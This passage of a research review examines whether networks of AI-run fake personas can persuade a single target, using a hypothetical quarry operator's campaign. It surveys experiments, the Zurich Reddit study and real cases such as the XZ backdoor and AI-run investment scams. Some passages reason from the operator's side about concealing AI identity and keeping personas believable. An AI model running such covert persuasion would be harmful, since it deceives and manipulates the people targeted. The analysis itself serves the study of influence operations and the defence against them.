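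After such a chat, participants' attitudes improved by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu gave way than when Yuu held out. For an operator, the useful comparison is with participants who had no companion. Compared with them, a Yuu who held out reduced the improvement by 0.36 points, while a Yuu who gave way increased it by about 0.27 points, which was not statistically significant. Without the chat, a Yuu who gave way did slightly worse than no companion, but this difference was not significant either.

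The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a sceptical companion protects people from persuasion than that a converted one persuades them. Even a sceptic that people knew was an AI could weaken the persuader's effect. A real neighbour who keeps objecting to the quarry would probably protect the councillor at least as much.

Sasaki and Inaba also found that participants' acceptance of the advice rose sharply in the turn when Yuu gave way. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants rated their acceptance while rereading the conversation, when they already knew how it had gone. They had also practised judging when an agent accepts persuasion.

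The preliminary chat seemed to matter. When Yuu gave way, participants who had chatted beforehand improved by 0.43 points more than those who had not. This fits the quarry operator's decision to have the retired teacher thank the councillor for her post about roads before mentioning the quarry. But the chat also doubled the number of turns and got participants thinking about their own habits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of friendliness from the effects of those changes. It also didn't test a friendly chat followed by an argument without a companion.

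### When the target does not know

None of these three experiments concealed that the agents were AI. If people discount agreement among AI agents because they think it all comes from one source, an operator who passes the agents off as six residents could increase informational influence, because the councillor would have reason to treat each account as a separate judgement. Normative influence could rise too, since she may care what her neighbours think of her but has little reason to worry about disagreeing with software. This is an inference from the experiments on source independence, and nobody appears to have tested it with a group of AI agents.

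A direct test would vary both the number of agents and whether participants know that they are AI. The quantity of interest would be the extra effect of a group when its nature is hidden:

gain from hiding = (effect of several hidden agents − effect of one hidden agent) − (effect of several known agents − effect of one known agent)

Song and colleagues measured the advantage of a group over a single agent only when participants knew the agents were AI. For three agents that disagreed with the participant, that advantage was 0.67 points. If it were no larger when the agents passed as people, hiding that they are AI would add nothing to the advantage of numbers. Hiding it could still make each account more persuasive, or keep the target from blocking them all.

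Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied a setting closer to a covert one. Groups of 24 played a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds and received a score for how similar their descriptions were. Some players were AI agents, and the human players did not know which. Afterwards, participants looked back at nine exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been human or AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt that partner's wording.

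In groups where up to half the members were AI agents, participants were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI. Across the whole experiment, a similar reluctance remained after the researchers controlled for how close the wording was to the participant's own and to the group's. If this reluctance extends to opinions, an operator benefits from hiding that its accounts are AI. The evidence is indirect, though. Participants' guesses were not assigned at random, so people may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the wording. Choosing a phrase for a shape is also very different from changing a view on a quarry.

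The share of AI agents in a group also affected who adapted to whom in the game. With three agents among 24 players, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike than in an all-human group. With eight agents they were 23 per cent less alike, and with 18 they were about as alike as with three. From eight agents upwards, the people moved towards the agents' original wording more than the agents moved towards the people's. Yet people agreed less with the group's final description when the agents dominated.

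Six accounts in a town are more like the three agents among 24 players, while an investment chat can be more like the 18 agents among 24. However, the 18-agent condition included only six people, and the game rewarded players for matching one another. These results are a reason to study closed groups run mostly by AI, but they don't show that such a group could change a belief.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, placed a single bot among real people. Around the time of the 2024 US election, 1,265 participants rated how far they believed political statements, read three responses, and could then change their ratings. All three responses came from other participants in the control condition, while in the treatment condition one came from a bot. The bot had been told whether the statement was true,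 drew on a collection of news articles, and tailored its reply to the reader's predicted news sources and style of argument.

Participants with the bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points for the control group. The researchers had told everyone that they might or might not meet a bot. When they asked later, 51 per cent of the treatment group said they had met one, as did 22 per cent of the control group, who had not. If the treatment group would have had the same share of false alarms without a bot, then the bot gave itself away to about 37 per cent of the remaining people:

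(51 − 22) / (100 − 22) ≈ 0.37

Many people therefore failed to spot a bot even after a warning that one might be there. On average, the bot also influenced people in a group where half reported meeting one, so suspicion doesn't seem to have cancelled its effect. It is harder to say how much suspicion reduced that effect, because the averages combine people who noticed the bot with people who did not.

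The comparison is of little use for judging the value of a group, because it involved only one bot at a time. It also can't separate the effect of personalization from that of good information, because every bot had both. A bot with the right answer and a library of articles has an advantage over a stranger with an opinion, and a sock puppet arguing a weak case would lack that advantage.

The bot did influence whom people chose to hear from next. About 70 per cent of the treatment group followed it at least once, and they also tended to choose human participants whose views were closer to its own. In a real campaign, a persona might lead the councillor towards residents who honestly favour the quarry. She would then hear support from real people as well as from the operator's accounts. However, Proma and colleagues showed participants only six responses to choose from, so the effect could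 be much weaker on a platform with thousands of accounts.

### Four accounts or one at equal exposure

Several accounts can post more than one account can and reach the target in more places, so some of a group's apparent influence may come from extra exposure. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tried to remove this advantage in a simulation with no human participants. Each trial had 12 AI agents playing ordinary users, who posted and voted over six rounds. In some trials, one hostile account argued for a position on a question of platform policy, and in others, four hostile accounts argued for it together. In both cases, after the first round, each simulated user saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones per round.

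Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. In the main set of four models, they moved the simulated users 0.06 points further than one account did, on a scale from −3 to +3. In a set of three larger models, they moved them 0.04 points less. Both differences were compatible with zero.

The result seems to conflict with that of Song and colleagues, who also kept the arguments equal and found that three speakers moved people more than one. But their participants saw three agents agree within a single conversation, while the simulated users saw one hostile post at a time. The four accounts also worked from the same argument, so they lacked the benefit that Harkins and Petty found when each speaker brings a new one. The simulation is a useful warning that effects of reach can be mistaken for effects of the number of accounts. It did not test what happens when a user sees several accounts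 agree, and Usman and Williamson say that it does not estimate effects on people.

### Why simulated targets cannot settle the matter

Two studies from 2026 directly compared opinion change in AI models and in people, and both found large differences. This weakens the case for replacing experiments on people with simulations, even though a researcher can simulate hundreds of campaigns without deceiving anyone.

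In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. The researchers then gave six AI models each participant's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion, along with the same comments, and had them answer as that person. Five of the six showed no significant overall bias in either direction. But their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model.

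The models' opinions also changed differently from people's. People often kept their original opinion, but tended to shift further than the models when they did change it. The models made small changes more often and usually took neutral positions. This difference matters a great deal when a campaign has one target. A simulated councillor might move slightly towards supporting the quarry after every comment, while the real one might ignore all six accounts, or ignore five and be won over by the sixth.

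The models also failed to predict which comments participants would find convincing, with a correlation close to zero between each model's rankings and the participants'. When the models had to infer a participant's starting opinion from demographic and personality data, all six failed to reproduce the participants' final opinions. An operator who rehearsed a campaign on a simulated target would therefore need to know the real target's starting opinion, and even then could not rely on the simulation to choose the best message.

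The second study used people who had actually changed their minds. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The researchers asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They scored between 0.08 and 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

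The models' errors were systematic. Replies that relied only on emotion changed the poster's view 42 per cent of the time, but the models predicted 24 per cent on average. Such replies were rare, so the exact gap is uncertain. The models also gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. Group pressure depends partly on the wish to belong, so a model that underrates emotional appeals may also underrate that pressure, though neither study tested groups.

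Small changes to the instructions could change which way a model erred. When Chen, Chen and Li had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, play the original poster, 38 per cent of its judgements wrongly predicted a change of mind and 8 per cent wrongly predicted none. When they asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, 9 per cent wrongly predicted a change and 38 per cent wrongly predicted none. A researcher could therefore make a simulated target seem easier or harder to persuade by changing only the model's instructions.

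Developers have released stronger models since these tests, but Pohl and colleagues found that newer and more capable models were not consistently better at imitating people. They also expect errors to build up in longer simulations, because each round starts from the opinions the model produced in the previous one. Over the many rounds of a weeks-long campaign, the simulated councillor could drift, by the fourth week, to opinions the real one would never hold.

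## How far AI arguments move a person, and what personalization adds

Researchers have tested persuasion by a single AI on real people far more thoroughly than persuasion by a group of agents. In most of the experiments, participants discuss a policy by text with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate their agreement with it before and after the conversation. The results give a rough idea of what one of the quarry operator's six accounts could achieve if the councillor spent ten minutes on it.

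### One conversation

Chen and colleagues, in experiments with more than 10,000 participants, also compared the chatbot with the kind of material campaigns already use. On in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, a three-minute video of a teacher matched the chatbot, with an effect of about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. The chatbot's ability to answer objections, which the video lacked, therefore either added little or only made up for something the video did better.

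In the second experiment, a newer model argued about tuition, transgender people's use of restrooms or the minimum wage, and was compared with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again had no advantage. The advertisements moved people 0.06 points further on the five-point scale, while the share of people who agreed was practically the same for both. But the conversations were brief, more like an exchange of comments than a debate. In a typical one, the participant typed about 90 words and the chatbot about 280.

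In the first experiment, the chatbot introduced itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. The two versions had the same effect, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about a fifth of the total effect. The experiments on groups left open whether hiding that a voice is an AI makes it more persuasive. For one voice arguing about policy, hiding it seems to add little, which fits other research on AI labels. But participants may not have believed a chat partner in an online survey who claimed to be human. They also had no reason to care what that stranger thought of them, while the councillor might care what a retired teacher in her own town thinks of her.

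In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the effect is the difference in average rating between the group the AI tried to persuade and the control group. The researchers report this difference in percentage points, which here means points on the agreement scale and not the share of people who agree.

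On average across all conditions, a conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted it by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word AI message that participants only read, which implies that the message shifted opinion by about 7 points. The 7-point figure is probably the better guide to the early weeks of the quarry campaign, when the councillor reads the accounts' comments but doesn't reply to them.

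### AI against expert persuaders

Earlier experiments disagreed about whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations, but results varied widely between studies. The evidence is also narrow, since nearly half of the participants came from the experiments by Chen and colleagues, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message. The newest model tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

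Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used later models and longer conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and found that AI was clearly more persuasive than people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, participants discussed UK policies with a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and competed for bonuses. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

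| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI writing at the debaters' length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without these limits | 13.9 |

The last two rows matter most for a sock-puppet campaign. The unrestricted AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. A persona has to write at a believable length and speed, because the councillor would soon become suspicious if the retired teacher answered every remark instantly with a 300-word essay. An operator who wants to keep the disguise therefore gives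 up much of what makes current AI more persuasive than a skilled human, although the AI still costs less and can write for all six accounts.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it gives. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. This evidence is partly correlational, because the limits changed the messages' length, speed and content at the same time. If the explanation is right, several accounts might get around the limits by each supplying a few claims over several weeks, but nobody appears to have tested that.

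The AI also did better at getting people to act. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. Giving a few pence in private is still very different from casting a recorded vote that people in a town will remember.

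### How the effect fades

Several of these experiments contacted participants again later. The results depend on the delay, and also on what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Measure | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Share agreeing about tuition | Five weeks | About 40% |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of three immigration questions | Five weeks | 57% |
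| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Average agreement, 100-point scale | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Average agreement, 100-point scale | Five to ten months | About 14% |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. An operator who wants a lasting change of belief should therefore expect little from one conversation. The quarry operator needs the effect to last only until the vote, and about half of the effect present in the first week could remain in the fifth. The accounts can also raise the subject again, but none of these experiments set out to test repeated conversations on one issue, so it's unclear whether repetition would restore the effect, build on it or annoy the target.

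### Why the average fits so few people

Most experiments measure opinions only before and after the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured them after every message from OpenAI's GPT-5, which argued against each participant's initial opinion. They sorted 84 people into two groups by how their opinions changed. One group of 44 moved by an average of 4 points out of 100. The other 40 moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved partway back.

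The average for all 84 people, about 23 points, is not typical of either group. The groups may be less distinct than they seem, because this kind of sorting method separates people into groups even when they differ only by degree. Still, the councillor might barely change her mind, or she might change it after the second message and have doubts by the fourth.

The same researchers had 106 people discuss a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 also moved these participants significantly more than a control conversation did. Persuasion by AI therefore extends beyond policy questions that people have hardly considered. However, the participants only rated a statement about the decision and did not have to act on it.

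Messages that relied on authority or personal standing were associated with smaller shifts in opinion, both in a group of 32 participants and in data from an earlier debate experiment. This could be a problem for an operator whose personas depend on who they claim to be. But the researchers did not assign the style of argument at random, so GPT-5 may have appealed to authority more often when a participant was resisting.

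### What personal data adds

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether personalization makes AI arguments more persuasive. If it does, it should be a major strength of a campaign aimed at one person, because the operator has time to study her.

The best-known evidence for personalization is a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). People debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about them: age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) summarizes the result as a gain of about 80 per cent in persuasiveness for AI with this information. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024, later updated), a survey of the field, is more cautious, saying that GPT-4 was about as persuasive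 as a human opponent without the data and significantly more persuasive with it.

Both comparisons are between GPT-4 and people. They don't by themselves establish how much the data helped GPT-4, because one result can be statistically significant and the other not, even if the two are close. An 80 per cent gain is also relative, so it can sound enormous when the effect it multiplies is small.

Hackenburg and Margetts, by contrast, found in 2024 that political messages GPT-4 fitted to the reader's characteristics were about as persuasive as its messages that were not. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization in conversation and on a much larger scale. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with demographic and political details, or used such details to select each reply. When the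 results were pooled, personalization added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point.

Personalization probably has a real effect, but a very small one compared with the 9.4 points gained in an average conversation. One possible reason is that demographic data reveal too little, since an operator who knows the councillor's age and education still doesn't know why she leans against the quarry. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some models in the 2025 experiments were given the participant's own reasons, and personalization still added less than a point.

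A second possibility is that strong general arguments leave little for personal data to improve. In the same experiments, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personalization. If the quarry's jobs figures would impress most people, they would probably impress the councillor too, and mentioning her profession may not add much.

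Conversation also gives a chatbot much of what a profile would contain. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a persuader revealed selected facts to steer a target towards one of three policy proposals. In some games, the persuader could see what the target already knew and valued. When the target was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's model o3 succeeded 65 per cent of the time with this information and 6 per cent without it. When the target was a person, o3 succeeded 51 per cent of the time without the information and did not do significantly better with it.

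People may have volunteered information that the program did not reveal, or been swayed by rhetoric that had no effect on the program. The analysis included only 78 of o3's games with human targets, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Conversation can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts also found no gain from personalization in one-way messages.

Two small experiments suggest the opposite. Timm and colleagues found that a chatbot that combined personal data with invented statistics changed participants' ratings in its favour 51 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a written argument by a human. But they had only 33 participants, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the personal data from the effects of the invented statistics and the conversation.

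Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and passed their heart rate and pupil size to a chatbot during some conversations. Participants moved towards the chatbot's view in 53 per cent of these conversations, compared with 26 per cent of the others. When the chatbot received this data, it also had instructions to judge the participant's state and adjust its tone, which may explain part of the difference. An operator of fake accounts can't measure the target's pulse, but the result hints that a person's reactions during a conversation may be more useful than a profile written beforehand.

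### When the profile is wrong

A profile can also contain mistakes. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested the effect of such mistakes in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, using two experiments with 658 and 642 people in the United States. Each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities. Some posts fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some fitted a person with opposite traits. AI wrote half of the posts and people the other half.

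In both experiments, readers rated wrongly personalized AI posts as less persuasive than generic ones. In the second, correct personalization gave no advantage over generic posts. The average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.93 for the right profile, 4.94 for no profile and 4.55 for the wrong one. Wrong personalization did not lower the ratings of posts by human writers, perhaps because they adapted their posts less than the AI did.

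The effects on actual donations were less consistent. In the first experiment, wrong personalization reduced donations, and correct personalization did not raise them above the level for generic posts. In the second, participants gave an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus to correctly personalized posts, 11.1 per cent to generic posts and 11.0 per cent to wrongly personalized posts.

These results make it possible to ask how accurate a profile must be before it is worth using. If *q* is the chance that the profile is right, then:

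expected benefit = *q* × (gain if right) − (1 − *q*) × (loss if wrong)

Personalization helps on average when *q*, the probability that the profile is right, is greater than loss / (gain + loss). For donations in the second experiment, the gain was 2.6 points and the loss 0.1, so personalization would help if the profile was right more than about 4 per cent of the time. For the ratings of AI posts there was no gain, so no level of accuracy would make personalization worthwhile. These results are too far apart to give a general threshold. The inaccurate profiles in the experiments were also wrong in nearly every respect, whereas a real operator is more likely to get most of the facts right and one important fact wrong.

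An operator who studies a single public official should make fewer mistakes than a program that guesses details about thousands of strangers, because the councillor's votes, interviews and posts are public. But one wrong detail could do more damage here than in a charity appeal. If the retired-teacher account mentions a daughter the councillor doesn't have, the councillor may start to ask how the account got its information.

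All of these experiments tailored the wording of a message to its reader. The quarry operator also uses information about the councillor to decide which personas to invent, such as the birdwatcher, and where they should appear. None of the personalization experiments described here tested these choices, so their small gains may understate how much a detailed profile helps an operator.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

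The most realistic test of personal data took place without the knowledge of the people in it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. This is the discontinued experiment whose comments *How Far Did They Go?* later analyzed. The researchers described the design and first results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

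The researchers replied to 1,061 posts, assigning each at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on earlier successful comments imitated the community's style. For every post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked one. A researcher then checked that reply for harmful content before it was posted.

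A reply counted as a success if the poster gave it a delta, the forum's mark for a comment that changed the poster's view. The researchers excluded deleted posts, which reduced the total to 478. The success rate was 0.18 for personalized replies, 0.17 for generic ones and 0.09 for those in the community's style. Direct replies to posts by human users had a success rate of 0.03.

The personalized and generic rates are almost the same, as expected from the larger experiments. But the comparison is imprecise. If the 478 posts were split about evenly, the true difference could range from 7 percentage points in favour of the generic replies to 10 in favour of the personalized ones. Errors in the guessed profiles may also have reduced the benefit of personalization.

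Replies that imitated the community succeeded roughly half as often as the other AI replies, which might mean that blending in makes an account less persuasive. However, a different, specially trained model wrote those replies, so the model could be responsible instead of the style.

The gap between AI and human comments attracted the most attention, but it is harder to interpret than the gaps between the AI conditions. The experiment randomly assigned the kind of AI reply each post received, while human users chose where to comment and how much effort to make. Each AI reply was also chosen as the best of 16 drafts, whereas many human comments are first thoughts. According to the abstract, the personalized replies ranked in the 99th percentile of individual users and the 98th percentile of users with many earlier awards, which suggests that low-effort commenters explain only part of the gap.

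Dropping the deleted posts could also have raised the success rates, for example if people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts. The published rates imply about 70 successes in the 478 posts. In the worst case, where none of the 583 missing posts led to an award, the overall rate would fall from about 15 per cent to 7. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent. This rate is per comment, and the accounts often commented more than once under the same post, so it isn't a direct check on the abstract.

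The accounts also lied about who they were. The Decoder describes one that claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another that claimed to have been a surrogate mother, while others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans. These false identities may have made the replies more persuasive, but the researchers did not vary them at random, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the arguments. That is probably the most important comparison missing from the study for anyone assessing sock puppets.

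### The dispute and the withdrawal

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. The moderators made it public in April 2025, calling it unauthorized psychological manipulation. They objected that the accounts had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and had used people's posting histories to target them. They also argued that the team had switched to personalized replies without a further ethics review. They noted that OpenAI had instead tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving unwitting users.

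Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unworkable. According to The Decoder, the researchers falsely told the AI models that the users had consented.

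The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the project. After the complaint, it formally warned the principal investigator but judged the risks to be minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the main account of the results is the short abstract written while the experiment was still running. Outsiders can't examine the full analysis or check whether the rates changed in the final data.

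According to the abstract, no user raised a concern that the comments came from AI. This is evidence about ordinary readers, who had no particular reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't establish whether Reddit's own systems detected anything. All the accounts on the moderators' list had been suspended by the time Retraction Watch covered the dispute. Neither news report dates the suspensions, which may have followed the moderators' announcement, so they can't be used to estimate how many accounts Reddit caught during the experiment.

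### What a delta measures

Even a perfectly reliable success rate from this forum would be weak evidence of how the councillor would respond. People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want to hear the other side, and its rules require every direct reply to challenge the post. The councillor has not asked the six strangers to argue with her about the quarry. She may not read their comments, and she may resist if she senses that they want something from her.

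Deltas are also awarded in public, on a forum that values open-mindedness. A poster can award one for a good point while keeping the original opinion, or because a polite and thorough reply seems to deserve it. A delta can mark a small change of view or a complete reversal. The abstract reports no later measurement of belief, so we don't know how many posters would have given the same answer a month later, or acted on it.

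The experiment also did not test a campaign. The researchers had 34 accounts but assigned each post only one opening reply, and they did not try to build relationships over weeks. More than four in five posters gave no award to a personalized reply, and the experiment does not show whether a second and third account, seemingly unconnected to the first, would have persuaded any of them.

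## Cases in which several fake identities worked on one person

In 2022, seemingly unrelated accounts pressed the programmer Lasse Collin to share control of his software. Collin alone maintained XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. He gave access to a volunteer, Jia Tan, who later used it to plant a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, reconstructed these events from public emails and the record of changes to the code.

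### Seven emails to a lone maintainer

Jia Tan began in October 2021 with a small, harmless patch (a proposed change to the code) and sent more good ones over the next six months. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of these patches had still not been accepted, although Collin had already accepted four. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. By late June Kumar had written four more times, saying that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Cox lists seven messages from the two accounts in about two months.

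Kumar and Ens put pressure on Collin by complaining, and Jia Tan offered him a way to relieve it. Neither complainer pointed to Tan until the last message, in which Kumar asked why Tan couldn't approve the patch directly. By then Collin had already thought of Tan as the solution. On 29 June he wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of December Tan could change the code without asking. The three appeared to be Singaporean, Indian and German, a mix that the security company Kaspersky jokes about. Collin had little reason to think that people so far apart were acting together.

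Cox concludes that the pressure worked, and it probably helped. But on 19 May, when Collin first wrote that Tan might get a bigger role, he had received only one complaint and one polite question. An overworked maintainer might have promoted a competent volunteer anyway, perhaps a little later. The claim that Kumar and Ens were fake is also an inference, based mainly on the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

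Tan released the backdoor in February 2024. The developer Andres Freund discovered it through the software, not the emails, and reported it on 28 March, 21 months after the last complaint. Earlier that week, another identity, Hans Jansen, had asked the Debian project, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the infected release, and several unknown names had supported the request. Debian adopted the release two days later and withdrew it the day after that. Cox's timeline contains no sign of AI, and a person could write the seven emails in an afternoon.

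### A fake company for one programmer

In March 2026 attackers took about two weeks to trick Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of the widely used JavaScript package axios, into installing malware. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces his account. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service. The workspace had the company's branding, channels where people shared LinkedIn posts, and what Saayman later presumed were fake profiles of the company's team and of other open-source maintainers. He then joined an online meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. During the meeting he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date, and he installed the missing item. It gave the attackers control of the machine and the credentials they needed to publish infected versions of axios.

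The Hacker News (2026) attributes the operation to the North Korean group UNC1069 and quotes Saayman saying that the attackers tailored it "specifically to me". Outsiders noticed the infected versions within an hour, and the site that distributes the package removed them after about three hours. As with XZ Utils, people found the harmful code before they learned about the fake identities.

The fake colleagues made the workspace look like it was in regular use, so a request to update some software seemed routine. They did not have to argue for anything, and most may never have addressed Saayman, so their numbers were used differently than in Asch's experiments. Saayman does not say how many identities there were or whether AI ran any of them. He did say the method resembled one in a Google report on the same group's AI-assisted social engineering.

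### Espionage emails with several correspondents

Proofpoint's *Look What You Made Me Do* describes TA453, a group that the security company believes works for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group usually posed as one journalist or researcher emailing one expert. In June 2022 it began to copy in other personas that it controlled, many of them using the names of real specialists. Proofpoint explains the change as an attempt to exploit social proof, and notes that it requires more personas for each target.

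The three cases that Proofpoint describes went differently:

- A persona asked an expert about Israel and the Gulf states and copied in a supposed colleague, who joined the conversation a day later. Proofpoint saw no harmful link or document.
- Three personas approached a specialist in genome research, with organ regeneration as the topic. The specialist replied, and the main persona sent a link to an infected document.
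- Four personas wrote to two academics at one university about a possible clash between the United States and Russia. One academic answered and then went silent. After a little over a week the main persona sent a link to an infected document anyway, with a reassurance that it was secure because it needed a password. Four days later a second persona apologized and sent the link again.

Proofpoint does not say whether anyone opened the documents, so the only certain success is that two people replied. Experts also reply to polite emails from a single stranger, and TA453 had relied on that for years. Without reply rates for its ordinary one-to-one emails, nobody can tell whether the extra personas made a reply more likely. In the last case, the second persona was useful because it let the operator try again, without seeming to nag, after the target stopped answering the first.

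Proofpoint does not mention any use of AI to write these emails, which were sent before ChatGPT's release. Current models could easily write consistent emails from four different people, but they could not supply the institutional email addresses such people would normally have. Proofpoint recognized the group partly by its use of ordinary Gmail or Outlook accounts.

### Investment groups where almost everyone is fake

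In a fake investment club, the operator sets up the fake identities first and then waits for a target to join. According to ASIC, the Australian securities regulator, the target usually sees a social media investment advertisement showing a well-known commentator's face, clicks on it and arrives in a messaging app, where the supposed expert or an "assistant" recommends shares. The SEC describes the same two roles in the American case of the four clubs, where a "professor" commented on the markets, an assistant dealt with members, and both passed on tips that they said came from AI-generated signals.

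An official quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *Public told to be wary when added to chat groups* warned that a chat of 30 people may include only one or two real outsiders. Hang Seng Bank describes a Hong Kong victim who was in a WhatsApp group of up to 100 people, some of whom posted screenshots of their supposed profits.

AI now seems to run whole groups of this kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud*, each group promoting a fake company called OPCOPRO had two AI-generated leaders and about 90 AI-generated members. The leaders answered questions in fluent local language and announced successful trades every day, and the members applauded. Some members also wrote to victims privately to reassure them. This went on for weeks before anyone asked for money. Check Point, which investigated the scheme, found that its mobile apps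 came from the official app stores but contained no trading function, so the operators could display any balance they liked. Check Point describes the communities as AI-generated, which slightly overstates its finding that many participants were probably automated or centrally controlled.

The private messages may matter more than the size of the group. A victim with doubts might not raise them in front of 90 enthusiasts but could mention them to one friendly member. The operator behind that member then learns of the doubts and can answer them before a real outsider hears them.

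These scams do take money from some people. Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Investment Scams Involving Chat Groups* (2026) reports at least 48 cases and losses of at least $3.6 million since May 2026, an average of about $75,000 a case. In those cases, advertisements offered free investment lessons and scammers posed as mentors. The FMA, Austria's financial regulator, called WhatsApp groups the new trend of 2025 in investment fraud. The largest single loss it reported across all investment fraud was around €830,000. None of these figures is a success rate, because nobody counts the people who joined a group and left without losing money.

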